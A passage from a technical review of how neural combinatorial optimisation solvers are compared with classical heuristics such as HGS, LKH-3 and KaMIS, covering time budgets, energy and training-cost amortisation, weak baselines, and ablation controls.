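The organisers gave every team a strong version of HGS, and all ten finalists used HGS. On the ordinary version of the problem, their average driving times differed by less than 0.1%. The organisers later judged many of the instances too small to allow any improvement over HGS. On the dynamic version, the winning team's average was 2.6% lower than the runner-up's. Both teams trained models to help decide which orders to send out and used HGS to plan the routes. The contest therefore did not settle whether networks or heuristics are better, but it showed that using part of a fixed time limit to run a learned component could improve results when the problem involved predicting future orders.

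*FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to eight problems and much larger instances, including tours of up to 10 million cities. It gives each solver an hour per instance and one CPU core, and neural solvers also get an RTX A6000 graphics card. Earlier suites each covered a single type of problem. Routing Arena (2023), for example, scores routing solvers both at a fixed time limit and on their anytime performance.

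Many solvers stop well before the one-hour limit, however. On the harder independent set instances, a diffusion model called SDDS finished in about 27 seconds with a gap of 5.2%, while KaMIS took about 274 seconds and reached 2.7%. On hard scheduling instances, a learned method had a gap of 1.0% after about a minute, and the commercial solver CPLEX had 0.01% after the full hour. Neither comparison is matched, because the figures don't include the classical solver's gap at the time the learned one stopped. Feng and colleagues rank solvers by quality and report time "for reference only", because hardware and programming language affect it so much.

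They deal with speed in a separate test on the travelling salesman problem. Researchers often present neural solvers as fast heuristics, but classical solvers also have fast settings, so Feng and colleagues ran both kinds that way. LKH-3 was limited to 1,000 trials. The test had 11 instances from a public library, and these four are typical:

| Cities | LKH-3 | SIL | DIFUSCO | LEHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
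| 1,002 | 0.70%, 0.2 s | 0.82%, 27 s | 4.25%, 3 s | 17.02%, 6 s |
| 3,038 | 0.68%, 1 s | 3.27%, 28 s | 11.85%, 31 s | 14.70%, 20 s |
| 5,915 | 1.43%, 2 s | 5.41%, 39 s | 3.31%, 52 s | 9.42%, 169 s |
| 18,512 | 1.22%, 5 s | 5.56%, 41 s | 30.67%, 266 s | 29.64%, 4,767 s |

LKH-3 was faster and found better solutions on all 11. It used one CPU core while the neural solvers also had a GPU, so the result holds however CPU threads are converted to GPU time. This is consistent with the 2022 results for POMO, which came from batches of small instances similar to the training data. In this comparison, the solvers handled one large instance at a time, and its size and layout usually differed from those in the training data. The SIL network, for example, had trained on instances with 1,000 cities.

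Unlike the 2022 studies, FrontierCO also tested optimisation programs that language models wrote and revised over 64 rounds. One such program had a mean gap of 6.5% on the hard vehicle routing instances, against 6.7% for HGS, and both used the full hour. Another beat KaMIS on the easier independent set instances, with a gap of 1.3% against 1.5%, but it ran for an hour while KaMIS typically stopped after less than four minutes. These programs are themselves heuristics, built from standard techniques such as local search, so there is largely no difference in hardware between the two sides.

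### How papers measured time in 2026

Some authors now report latency. In *EDISCO*, Chen and Han (2026) present a diffusion model for routing problems and time it on one instance at a time (batch size 1), using a GPU and a single CPU thread. They re-timed nearly all the other neural solvers on their own machine instead of copying published times. They also ran Concorde, LKH-3 and HGS on it, with the default number of trials.

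Learned solvers have improved a great deal since 2022. In Chen and Han's table, POMO's tours for 500 cities are 22% too long, while EDISCO's are 0.018% too long. EDISCO takes 0.28 seconds and LKH-3 takes 4.64 seconds. With 1,000 cities, EDISCO takes 1.28 seconds to find a tour 0.52% longer than the reference tour, which LKH-3 takes 17.5 seconds to produce.

These pairs of times come from the same computer, but they don't show which solver is faster at equal quality, because the LKH-3 time is for a complete default run, which ends with a better tour. In the fast setting that Feng and colleagues used, LKH-3 came within 0.70% of the best tour for 1,002 cities in 0.2 seconds. The instance and the processor were different, but LKH-3 might well match EDISCO's 0.52% if stopped after 1.28 seconds. A gap of 0.018% is much harder to reach quickly, so EDISCO's lead at 500 cities is more likely to be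 real. An anytime curve for LKH-3 would show which solver is faster in each case.

The vehicle routing times are even easier to misread. For HGS, Chen and Han list 1.01 seconds with 50 customers, 20.03 with 100, 60.02 with 200 and 240 with 500. HGS keeps searching until it reaches a set limit, so these round numbers are almost certainly time limits. With 100 customers, EDISCO reaches a gap of 0.26% in 0.10 seconds. HGS may have reached the same gap long before its 20 seconds were up, so these times don't show that EDISCO is 200 times as fast.

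A table of latencies can also include batch averages. Chen and Han list 0.006 seconds for POMO's eight-map version on 100 cities. This is probably an average over a batch, because POMO builds a tour in about 100 consecutive steps, which would leave only 60 microseconds for each, and because the figure is close to the 0.009 seconds per instance implied by Liu and colleagues' full batches. In another table, on vehicle routing with 1,000 customers, Chen and Han state that two of the times are published totals divided by 100. They compare one of these, 43 seconds for the rival solver UDC, with 1.2 seconds for EDISCO and report a 36-fold speedup, but the two times come from different hardware and measure different things.

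Chen and Han also state that the computational budgets remain "method-specific". Each solver runs at its own usual setting, such as a number of denoising steps or search cycles. Their protocol standardises how time is measured but does not give every method the same amount.

Soleymani, Karalias and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same difficulty in *Fast Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Parallel Oracles*. Their network produces many rough scorings of the possible choices in one pass, a simple routine turns each into a valid solution, and the program keeps the best. They tested it on the quadratic assignment problem, which places facilities so that those with heavy traffic between them are close together. The network took 0.036 seconds per instance and the next best neural method took 1.56, but the second figure came from an earlier publication. They call the comparison "not fully controlled",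 though their method would still be the fastest if all the published times were ten times shorter.

That margin is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty about hardware. It works for ranking neural methods by speed, but it doesn't help when comparing them with classical search, where the difference in quality is very large. The network's average gap was 26.4%, compared with 0.04% after one second for a tabu search from 1991, which explores small changes while avoiding recent ones.

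The results were closer on maximum cut, the problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups. With 1,000 candidates per graph, the network had a gap of 0.87% after 0.21 seconds. Breakout local search, a classical method, had a gap of 0.22% after one second and 0.14% after ten. Soleymani and colleagues point out that these time limits are about 5 and 48 times the network's running time. They didn't stop the local search at 0.21 seconds, so the results don't show which method is better at equal time, though they favour the local search for anyone who can wait a second.

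## The view that energy and training should be counted

A user can download HGS and run it immediately, whereas a learned solver must be trained before it solves its first instance. Giving both the same solving time leaves out that training. On this view, a fair comparison counts all the resources each solver uses. The usual measure is energy, because joules put CPU and GPU use on the same scale.

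The training time left out of a comparison can be large. In *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2020), training a network by reinforcement learning on 12.8 million samples with one graphics card took 8 hours for 20 cities, 40 hours for 50, 108 hours for 100 and 496 hours for 200. Ten times as many cities therefore took about 62 times as long. *Learning for routing* (2025), a review of the field, recommends that papers state the training hardware, data and time.

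Classical solvers can also require up-front computation. LKH has many adjustable parameters, and Liu and colleagues used an automatic program to tune them on training instances. They report that the tuning generally took much less time than training the networks.

### Solving energy without training

Liu and colleagues also recorded electricity use in their 2022 tests. Dividing their totals by the 10,000 instances in each test set gives the energy per instance:

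| Cities | POMO, one map | POMO, eight maps | LKH, to POMO's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, clustered | 0.03 J | 0.42 J | 0.62 J |
| 100, uniform | 0.26 J | 2.59 J | 1.07 J |
| 100, clustered | 0.27 J | 2.73 J | 1.21 J |

The solver that takes less time can use more energy, even when training is excluded. On 100 uniform cities, POMO with eight maps took a third as long as LKH but used 2.4 times as much energy. Average power was about 295 watts for POMO and 41 watts for LKH.

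With one map, POMO saved about 0.8 J per instance. Training takes a week, and if the computer drew 250 watts throughout (an assumed figure), it would use 151 million joules (MJ). POMO would have to solve roughly 190 million instances to save that much energy.

### Spreading the cost over many instances

The usual reply is that training happens once, while the network may go on to solve millions of instances. Spreading the resources used in training over later uses is called amortisation, and some applications solve enough instances to justify it. In *Learning the Efficient Frontier*, Chatigny, Sergienko and colleagues (2023) trained a network to imitate a program that computes the best investment portfolio for a given level of risk. Financial simulations solve this problem repeatedly under different market conditions, and the network was up to 615 times as fast as the original program. Even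 so, it would take about 4.2 billion evaluations to offset the emissions from training. A bank running large simulations might reach that number, but a firm with 1,000 problems a day would need more than 11,000 years.

Engineers have made a similar calculation for topology optimisation, the problem of deciding where to put material in a mechanical part. *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (2026) divides the time spent on training and data by the time saved per design at equal quality. One learned method would make up for that initial time after at most 5.3 million uses on a 256 × 256 grid, and at most 24.7 million on a 64 × 64 grid, where each use saves less. These figures compare processor time on two different GPUs, so they don't measure energy use.

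A second reply is that no results table counts the human effort that went into LKH. Bello and colleagues presented learned solvers as a way to avoid much of the hand-engineering that goes into a solver for a single task. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers have worked on the travelling salesman problem for about 70 years and are still improving its solvers.

The omission applies to both sides, though, because people also design network architectures and assemble training sets. For someone choosing a solver today, all of this work is in the past. If a published network already suits the user's instances, its training is in the past too, and only the energy used for solving matters. Training counts for anyone who still has to train a network.

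Language models have also made the effort of designing a heuristic easier to measure. In *ReFrame*, Thach, Huynh and Chan (2025) had a language model write and revise heuristics for seven optimisation problems. Each took under 100 minutes and cost under $0.15, and a person had to write a median of 38 lines of code. If these heuristics are good enough for the task, human design effort is a much weaker reason to leave training out of the comparison.

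### The Amortized Efficiency Threshold

*An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers* (Afifi, 2026) quantifies the argument about volume by defining a threshold, the number of instances a learned solver must handle before it has saved as much energy as its training used.

The calculation starts by requiring both solvers to meet the same quality standard, such as routes within 5% of the best-known ones. Otherwise, a network could save energy by returning bad routes.

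The next quantity is the energy each solver uses per original instance. With 50 customers, POMO's 50 starts on each of 8 maps produce 400 solutions, but these still count as one instance because the user asked for one plan. Extra starts and maps therefore raise the energy per instance. Dividing by the number of solutions instead would understate the network's energy per instance by a factor of 400.

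The training debt $D$ is the energy spent on training, which later savings have to recover. If $e_{\text{net}}$ and $e_{\text{heur}}$ are the energies per instance, the threshold is

$$\text{AET} = \frac{D}{e_{\text{heur}} - e_{\text{net}}}.$$

If the network uses at least as much energy per instance as the heuristic, it never makes up for the energy used to train it, and the threshold is infinite. The threshold is also infinite if the network fails the quality requirement.

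In Afifi's main example, a network with the Attention Model's encoder trained on 4 million random vehicle routing instances with 50 customers. Training used 4.62 MJ. On a Windows computer, the network then used 6.60 J per instance, against 40.69 J for a 10-second run of HGS. The threshold is

$$\frac{4{,}620{,}000}{40.69 - 6.60} \approx 135{,}000 \text{ instances}.$$

After 100,000 instances, the network has used 5.28 MJ in total and HGS 4.07 MJ. After 200,000, the totals are 5.94 MJ and 8.14 MJ. A company solving 1,000 instances a day would reach the threshold in about four and a half months.

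The training energy that must be recovered depends on when training stops. Afifi saved copies of the network during training, and the first one to meet the 5% requirement had taken only 1.41 MJ to train. With the same solving energy, its threshold would be about 41,500 instances. That figure leaves out the energy needed to find out which copy is good enough.

Training a network of this size takes little energy in absolute terms. The 4.62 MJ is about 1.3 kilowatt-hours, or roughly 20 cents of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. An hour of a developer's time costs far more.

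### Short runs of the heuristic

HGS can get within 5% of the best-known routes for 50 customers in less than 10 seconds. Afifi also tested short runs, which met the same requirement using 0.184 J per instance. At the power of the long runs, that would be about a twentieth of a second of search.

The network uses 6.60 J per instance, 36 times as much as a short HGS run. Solving more instances therefore cannot make up for the energy used in training, and each one widens the gap. The training energy alone would be enough for 25 million short HGS runs.

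The threshold of 135,000 therefore applies only to a user who would accept routes 5% too long but would run HGS for 10 seconds anyway. A user who wants better routes has a reason to search longer, but no network in the study met a 3% requirement.

An earlier version of the paper was much more favourable to learned solvers. It gave HGS between 1 and 120 seconds per instance, and the threshold ranged from about 56,000 instances for the shortest runs to about 700 for the longest. Afifi concluded then that critics of training energy had found "the right cost and the wrong conclusion". That version also measured quality against HGS's solutions and reported that the network matched them, which is hard to reconcile with the later failure to meet 3%. According to the newer abstract, short heuristic runs use less energy than any network that met the requirement.

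### Larger instances, precision and batch size

Afifi repeated the measurements with 100 customers and on a second computer, an Nvidia GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module. The networks ran with ordinary 32-bit numbers and with 16-bit numbers, which take less memory and energy. The table gives the energy per instance and the threshold against a long HGS run:

| Customers, computer | 32-bit energy | 32-bit threshold | 16-bit energy | 16-bit threshold |
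|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, Windows | 6.60 J | 135,500 | 2.52 J | 121,000 |
| 100, Windows | 45.52 J | none | 14.09 J | 1,053,400 |
| 50, GH200 | 5.05 J | 23,200 | 2.37 J | 22,800 |
| 100, GH200 | 32.34 J | at least 140,000 | 12.75 J | at least 122,400 |

With 100 customers on the Windows computer, the 32-bit network used more energy than even the long HGS run, so it could never offset the energy used to train it. Switching to 16-bit numbers cut the network's energy use by more than two thirds and lowered the threshold for offsetting training to about a million instances. With 50 customers, the same switch hardly moved the threshold because the network already used far less energy than the long HGS run. The two GH200 figures for 100 customers are minimums because part of the training energy is missing from the records.

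These results come from batches of 64 instances. With 256 instances per batch, the 100-customer networks no longer fitted in the Windows computer's 20 GB of graphics memory. The 32-bit network then used 176 J per instance instead of 46 J, probably because data spilled into slower system memory. The 16-bit network used 27 J, which doubled its threshold to 2.09 million.

A user may also have fewer than 64 instances to solve at once, which leaves the batch too small. If requests arrive at a steady rate $\lambda$ and each can wait for a time $L$, a batch holds at most about $1 + \lambda L$ of them. With one request every two seconds and a maximum wait of ten seconds, that is six instances. Afifi warns against applying a threshold measured with full batches to partly filled ones.

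### Looser and stricter requirements

Only networks that meet the quality requirement enter the comparison. Afifi tried many combinations of network, precision and method of generating routes. With the requirement set at 5%, 76 combinations met it on problems with 50 customers, and 50 combinations met it on problems with 100 customers. All of them used more energy than the short HGS run chosen for that requirement.

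Loosening the requirement to 10% changed the result for 100 customers. At least one network now used less energy than the chosen HGS run, so it had a finite threshold. No network used less energy than HGS with 50 customers. The looser requirement allows networks that build fewer routes per instance, which probably explains the change.

Very simple heuristics can also meet a 10% requirement. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, the savings rule came within about 6% on vehicle routing instances with up to 100 nodes. Those were different instances, but such a construction rule would probably use less energy than HGS, so the network's advantage might disappear again.

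### What the energy figures include

In the Windows comparison, Afifi counted the energy used by both the CPU and the GPU for the network, but only the CPU for HGS. Including the idle GPU while HGS runs lowers the threshold from 135,000 to about 121,000. Adding a constant 25 watts for the rest of the computer to the original figures instead lowers the threshold to about 104,000, because HGS takes longer per instance.

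On the GH200, the measurement covers the whole module for both solvers, so the energy counted for HGS includes that of a GPU it doesn't use. The thresholds in the table imply that a long HGS run used about 170 J on the GH200, four times as much as on the Windows computer. This explains most of the difference between the two computers' thresholds, so the lower GH200 thresholds are weak evidence that the networks themselves were more efficient.

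The debt counts only the energy used to train the final network. Researchers usually train many versions before they settle on one, and the earlier version of the paper suggested that this could multiply the training energy by 10 to 100. That would raise the threshold in the main example to between 1.35 million and 13.5 million instances.

For networks that learn from solved examples, producing the examples also takes energy, which *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026), a review of methods for the equations of physics, includes in its break-even formula. If each of $n$ examples takes $c$ joules to produce, the energy that the model must save to break even rises by $nc$ joules. Afifi's networks didn't need solved examples, but the language model that Jiang and colleagues trained used 500,000 for each problem. If producing an example takes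 as much energy as the classical run that the model later replaces, the model must solve at least 500,000 instances to make up for the examples alone. The real number is probably higher, since a near-optimal example takes longer to compute than a solution of the model's quality.

Afifi tested only randomly generated instances of one problem, in two sizes, and 4 million training instances may not be enough for these networks to reach their best performance. A better network might meet a 2% or 3% requirement, and HGS would then need longer runs to match it. The study doesn't show how the two would compare in that case.

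### Retraining when the instances change

A single threshold applies only if the instances keep coming from the same distribution. Liu and colleagues describe a delivery company that expands to a second city with different traffic and a different spread of customers. The heuristic can run there unchanged, but the network may no longer be good enough.

Neural solvers can lose a little or a lot of solution quality on instances unlike those they were trained on. In tests on 100 uniformly distributed cities, POMO had a gap of 0.13% after training on such instances and 0.92% after training on clustered ones. DACT, a network that improves an existing tour step by step, had a gap of 0.66% after training on 100 cities and 27.5% after training on 50. If the gap had to be within 5%, POMO would still qualify without retraining, but DACT would need retraining.

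Suppose that a network solves $R$ instances before a new one has to replace it, and that each replacement costs the full debt. The average energy per instance is then

$$e_{\text{net}} + \frac{D}{R}.$$

This is lower than the heuristic's energy only if $R$ exceeds the threshold, so each new network must save more energy than its training used before it becomes obsolete. In Afifi's main example, a company that has 1,000 instances a day and retrains every 90 days solves 90,000 instances with each network. Training adds 51 J per instance, for a total of about 58 J, and running HGS for 10 seconds would use less.

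Adapting the old network may take less energy than training a new one. If each update took a fifth of the original training energy, it would add about 10 J per instance. The network would then again use less energy than the 10-second runs, once it had solved enough instances to offset its initial training, but still far more than the short runs.

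## How much the result depends on the choice of classical baseline

A weak classical baseline makes a comparison misleading even when both solvers get the same number of attempts, seconds or joules. Accorsi and colleagues reproduce Vidal's results for three classical solvers on the X instances, the 100 vehicle routing benchmarks on which he tested HGS. All three ran on the same computer for the same time. The mean gap was 0.11% for HGS, 0.19% for SISR, which repeatedly removes strings of neighbouring customers from the routes and reinserts them, and 4.01% for OR-Tools. A learned solver with a gap of 2% would beat OR-Tools but lose to the other two.

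OR-Tools is nevertheless a common baseline. Accorsi and colleagues write that most machine-learning papers wrongly count it among the best open-source solvers for vehicle routing. Its gap also tends to grow with problem size, from 1.4% on an X instance with 100 customers to 7.9% on the largest, with 1,000. The choice between HGS and SISR matters much less. HGS was better on average, but SISR had a smaller gap on the 1,000-customer instance (0.24% against 0.54%).

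*Just Initialize* (Zhao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for vehicle routing with 5,000 customers. OR-Tools took 2 minutes, and its routes were 25.7% longer than those of LKH-3. Three learned solvers took between 1.4 and 2.6 minutes, and their routes were 20% to 22% longer than those of LKH-3. If OR-Tools had been the only classical method in the table, all three would have won. Two of them were also faster than OR-Tools, so equal time would not have changed their wins over it. The table gives no time for LKH-3.

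Simple construction rules differ just as much. For 500 cities, *Position* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists a gap of 21.0% for the Attention Model with greedy decoding. That beats nearest insertion (24.6%), which always adds the city closest to the partial tour, but not random insertion (12.2%) or farthest insertion (10.6%). The choice of exact solver matters too. According to Accorsi and colleagues, papers that give a simple formulation of vehicle routing to a general solver such as Gurobi report solving problems with only about 20 customers, while the specialised VRPSolver consistently handles up to 200.

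### The dispute over physics-inspired graph networks

Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2022), in *Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks*, proposed a method that trains a new network on each graph it has to solve. It is therefore not a learned solver in the usual sense, and its running time includes training. The network gives each node $i$ a probability $p_i$ of belonging to the solution, using information from nearby nodes. For independent sets, training minimises

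$$L = -\sum_i p_i + P\sum_{(i,j)\in E} p_i\,p_j,$$

where $E$ is the set of edges. The first term rewards large sets and the second penalises sets that contain neighbours, with $P$ (here 2) setting the size of the penalty. The program then rounds each probability to 0 or 1 and removes one node from any pair of neighbours that remains. With a different formula in place of $L$, the same network can split the nodes into two groups for the maximum cut problem.

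"Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks" tests a graph neural network mainly on random regular graphs, in which every node has the same number of neighbours, here either 3 or 5. On graphs with up to a few hundred nodes, the paper compares the network with one classical algorithm for each problem: Boppana–Halldórsson for independent sets and Goemans–Williamson for maximum cut. Both algorithms slow down quickly as graphs grow. On graphs with up to a million nodes, the paper compares the network only with theoretical upper bounds. It concludes that the network "performs on par or outperforms existing solvers" and can handle millions of variables.

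The comparison was weak because of the classical baselines it used, not because the network had more runs. Schuetz and colleagues gave the network at most five attempts per graph and repeated the training only when a result was obviously poor. Goemans–Williamson had 100 attempts, although these were probably quick random roundings of the result of a single slow calculation.

Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, ran degree-based greedy on the same types of graph. With 5 neighbours per node, it found sets 6% larger than the network's. On a million nodes it was more than 10,000 times as fast, running on a laptop. They call this rule a "minimal benchmark" that any new algorithm must beat, and point out that other standard methods do much better. One of these is simulated annealing, a local search that sometimes accepts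 a worse solution, and does so less often as the search goes on. The table gives approximate set sizes as a share of the upper bound:

| Method | 3 neighbours | 5 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Degree-based greedy | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Estimated optimum | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi argue that these graphs are too easy for comparing good solvers, since annealing comes so close to the estimated optimum. They propose using graphs with more than 16 neighbours per node, where theory suggests that large independent sets form separate clusters and a search can get stuck in the wrong one.

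Boettcher (2022), in *Inability of a graph neural network heuristic to outperform greedy algorithms*, examined maximum cut on graphs with 3 neighbours per node. The network cut about 1.28 edges per node, about 8% below the estimated optimum of roughly 1.39. Boettcher counted only the improvement over a random split, which already cuts 0.75 edges per node, and by that measure the network was more than 15% short of the optimum.

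He then tried a basic local search that repeatedly moves a random node to the other group if doing so would increase the cut, and stops when no such node is left. It did almost as well as the network. A longer version continued for about five more moves per node, always moving one of the worst-placed nodes even if the cut temporarily shrank. This reduced the shortfall to about 6%, and the running time still grew only in proportion to the size of the graph.

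Schuetz and colleagues answered both comments. In *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (2023), they argued that sparse random graphs are unrepresentative, because greedy rules do well on them and real networks often contain highly connected hubs. They also improved their method by switching to GraphSAGE, a different type of graph network, and raising the penalty $P$ to 10. It then matched degree-based greedy on graphs with 3 neighbours per node but was still slightly worse on graphs with 5. They wrote, "We do not claim to outperform all heuristics," which is much weaker than their original conclusion.

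*Reply to: Inability of a graph neural network heuristic to outperform greedy algorithms* (2023) reports that GraphSAGE raised the cut to 1.337 edges per node. It acknowledges that Boettcher's longer search was still about 2% better by his measure.

Their argument about speed is that the network updates all nodes in parallel, whereas a greedy rule adds them one at a time. After they simplified a slow final check, the network's total time grew roughly as $n^{0.8}$ with the number of nodes, compared with $n^{1.15}$ for degree-based greedy. However, greedy starts far ahead. Suppose the simpler check cut its lead at a million nodes from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. If both trends continued, the network would catch up at

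$$10^6 \times 100^{1/(1.15-0.8)} \approx 5\times 10^{11}\ \text{nodes}.$$

The $n^{0.8}$ trend cannot continue indefinitely, because a program has to read every node at least once. Running time can grow more slowly than the graph only while the GPU has spare capacity.

The objection about sparse graphs is stronger, but the evidence for it in the replies is thin. Schuetz and colleagues point to their results on seven graphs from Gset, a public benchmark collection for maximum cut. They describe these graphs as dense, although the average number of neighbours per node ranges from 2 to 20. The network also lost to breakout local search and a tabu search on all seven, with cuts 1.0% to 2.0% smaller than the best known. They cite their own work on graph colouring as evidence that such networks can beat greedy rules on dense graphs. For independent sets, the tests by Wu and colleagues, with best-of-20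 greedy and KaMIS, are a better model because they include much denser graphs.

The critics were right that the original claim did not hold for sparse random graphs, and that a comparison with a few lines of classical code would have shown this. But they tested the method on too few other problems to rule it out in general. The replies gave good reasons to think the first network was a poor example of its type. However, the improved version only matched a minimal benchmark on the easier graphs, and simulated annealing still did much better.

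### Whether the network or the search finds the solution

Many solvers described as neural run a classical search as their last step. If such a solver beats a strong baseline, most of its advantage may come from the search.

Bae ran the 2-opt test not only on the Attention Model but also on POMO and Sym-NCO, a network whose training makes use of the symmetries of the map. On the same half-clustered workload, with about 3 milliseconds of 2-opt per tour, the mean gaps were:

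| Network | Best of 100 samples | 2-opt on that best tour | 2-opt on all samples, best kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Model | 28.17% | 2.53% | 1.02% |
| Sym-NCO | 16.01% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| POMO | 14.97% | 4.74% | 1.28% |

2-opt removed between two thirds and nine tenths of the gap when applied to a single tour. POMO was the best of the three networks before 2-opt and the worst after it, so raw samples would have been a poor basis for choosing which network to combine with local search. POMO drew random samples here, which suit it badly. Bae started 2-opt only from neural tours. Running it from 100 randomised insertion tours as well would have indicated how much the networks contributed to the final 1%.

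Earlier studies replaced the network to test how much it contributed. Böther, Kißig and colleagues (2022) examined a well-known 2018 solver for independent sets in *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization*. The solver's network scores the nodes, and the program adds high-scoring nodes to many partial solutions. The solver also uses the graph-shrinking rules and local search of KaMIS.

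When Böther and colleagues replaced the network's scores with random numbers, the results barely changed. On 500 graphs derived from logic problems, the average set had 426.25 nodes with the trained network and 426.48 with random scores. On a second collection, of 37 graphs, the averages were 76.49 and 76.51. The random version also used two extra search techniques, so its slightly higher averages are weak evidence that random scores are better. Without the parts borrowed from KaMIS, the trained network found a complete solution for only 2 of the 500 graphs in the time allowed.

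The same replacement made LwD, the reinforcement-learning solver that Wu and colleagues also tested, noticeably worse, so its network had learned something that helped the search. This control is informative because it gave different results for the two solvers, and it takes almost no effort to run.

Xia and colleagues applied the idea to large travelling salesman problems. The solvers they studied use a network to produce a heatmap, which gives every pair of cities a score for how likely the edge between them is to belong to the best tour. A search based on k-opt moves then favours edges with high scores. Xia and colleagues replaced the network with a formula they call SoftDist, which depends only on the distances $d_{ij}$ and one adjustable number $\tau$:

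$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}/\tau}}.$$

The formula gives short edges high scores, and a smaller $\tau$ strengthens this preference. With the usual search settings, it beat three of the four learned heatmaps on 1,000 cities. The exception was the diffusion model, DIFUSCO, which had a gap of 1.18%, compared with 2.20% for the formula. With different search settings, even a heatmap of almost all zeros reached a gap of 1.85%, while the learned heatmaps ranged from 1.56% to 2.11%.

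Min (2024), in *Comment on paper*, disputed the conclusion. Min had helped develop UTSP, one of the learned heatmaps. Under the second settings, UTSP had a gap of 1.65% on 1,000 cities, against 1.73% for SoftDist. He also objected that Xia and colleagues had counted file handling only in UTSP's running time and had tuned only their own method. These are fair points, but 0.08 percentage points is a small gain from training a network, and on 500 cities SoftDist was ahead (1.03% against 1.09%).

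*Beyond the Heatmap* (2024) dealt with the objection about tuning by choosing the search settings separately for each heatmap. It also introduced a rule that scores an edge by whether it leads to a city's nearest neighbour, second nearest, and so on, according to how often optimal or near-optimal tours use such edges. More than 94% of their edges lead to one of the five nearest cities. The mean gaps were:

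| Source of the scores | 500 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 0.66% | 1.16% | 3.79% |
| Neighbour rank | 0.50% | 0.85% | 2.13% |
| SoftDist | 0.43% | 0.80% | 2.94% |
| UTSP | 0.90% | 1.53% | not tested |
| DIFUSCO | 0.33% | 0.53% | 2.36% |

After tuning, the search did worse with UTSP's scores than with no scores. DIFUSCO halved the gap of the unguided search on 500 and 1,000 cities, but the neighbour rule beat it on 10,000. Producing DIFUSCO's heatmaps for 1,000 cities took 12 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for the search. The simple rules need almost no preparation, so at equal total time their searches could have run more than four times as long.

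None of these heatmap solvers was competitive with LKH-3 when Xia and colleagues gave it the same processor and search time. LKH-3's gap was less than a tenth of the heatmap solvers' gaps on problems with 500 and 1,000 cities, and about a quarter to a third on problems with 10,000.

The networks in these studies date from 2018 to 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. A newer solver passed a similar test. *Self-Supervised Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints via Frank-Wolfe* (2026) starts from a relaxed version of the travelling salesman problem that allows fractions of edges, and uses a network to adjust the edge weights before building a tour. On 100 cities, the best of ten tours averaged 8.03 in length with the network and 8.86 with random noise in its place. On 1,000 cities, the lengths were 25.03 and 65.51.

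However, the noise may have been too easy to beat. It had a standard deviation of 0.2, and 1,000 cities have 499,500 possible edges. If the noise applied to all of them, about 3,000 would have received a weight above 0.5 by chance, three times as many as a tour contains. Feeding in the relaxed solution unchanged or using a neighbour rule would be a harder test.

Classical methods have also improved. Zhao and colleagues' program, which uses no training, groups nearby cities, searches for a good order of the groups, expands this order into a full tour and refines it. On 100,000 cities it came within 3.65% of LKH-3 in 12 seconds, while the best learned solver in their table had a gap of 3.83% after 11.5 minutes. On 5,000 cities one learned solver found better tours, with a gap of 1.68% against 3.30%, but it took 57 seconds compared with a quarter of a second.

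### Problems without a specialised heuristic

Learned solvers might still be useful for problems that have no equivalent of LKH-3 or HGS. Accorsi and colleagues accept that learned solvers are meant to be versatile and need little manual engineering. They still want results tables to include the best specialised algorithm, to show how much solution quality is lost in exchange for versatility. Xia and colleagues go further and call direct comparisons between general-purpose learned solvers and LKH-3 unfair, because LKH-3 relies on expert knowledge of particular problems. They do not extend this defence to heatmap solvers, whose k-opt search is also hand-designed for tours.

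Böther and colleagues provide some evidence for the defence. They also tested the weighted version of the independent set problem, where each node has a weight and the goal is to find the set with the largest total weight. KaMIS needed new shrinking rules for this version, accepted only whole-number weights, and could not handle the large weights in a collection of Amazon graphs. Their tree search needed little change, and it found the best sets on one type of random graph. But it ran out of memory on the Amazon graphs, which only Gurobi solved. So on an unusual problem, a neural solver's main competitor may be another general tool, such as Gurobi.

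A convincing test would use a problem for which nobody has written a dedicated solver, such as vehicle routing with an unusual combination of constraints. The researchers would choose the problem after fixing the design of the learned solver. The baselines would be Gurobi, simulated annealing, a plain local search and OR-Tools, which is reasonable here because it accepts many kinds of constraint. Researchers would spend the same working time adapting each method, and each would get the same computing time, including any training. The comparison should also include a heuristic written by a language model, like those of Thach, Huynh and Chan.

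Results on the travelling salesman problem can't support this defence, however good they are, because few problems have better specialised heuristics.

### Control runs

For a solver that combines a network with a search, four runs at equal total time would separate the two contributions. The gaps in this example are invented:

| Starting tour | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest insertion | 8.0% | 2.1% |
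| Network | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The network builds much better tours than the insertion rule, but after the search its advantage is only 0.1 points. A paper that compared the 2.0% with a classical solver at 4.0% would be correct about which program did better, but it would be wrong to credit the network with the difference. The researchers should tune the search separately for each row, because settings that suit one starting tour can be poor for another. They should also repeat the runs with different random seeds, since chance alone could produce a 0.1-point difference.

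If the network guides the search instead of supplying a starting tour, the controls are constant scores, random scores and a simple distance rule. The distance rule matters most. Random scores can misdirect the search, so they are easy to beat.

The last run uses the best specialised solver available, stopped when the learned solver stops. For vehicle routing, that is HGS or SISR, including very short runs like those in Afifi's energy tests. For independent sets, it is KaMIS, or at least a degree-based greedy algorithm.

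## How much the result depends on the sample budget and on choices made after seeing results

Even against a strong baseline, the winner can depend on the sample budget. The language model that Jiang and colleagues trained beat more of the classical rules with 16 samples than with eight, while the rules' results stayed the same. Rankings can also reverse as the budget grows when both methods get the same number of samples, because one best-of-k curve may start higher than the other and fall faster.

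### One network trained in two ways
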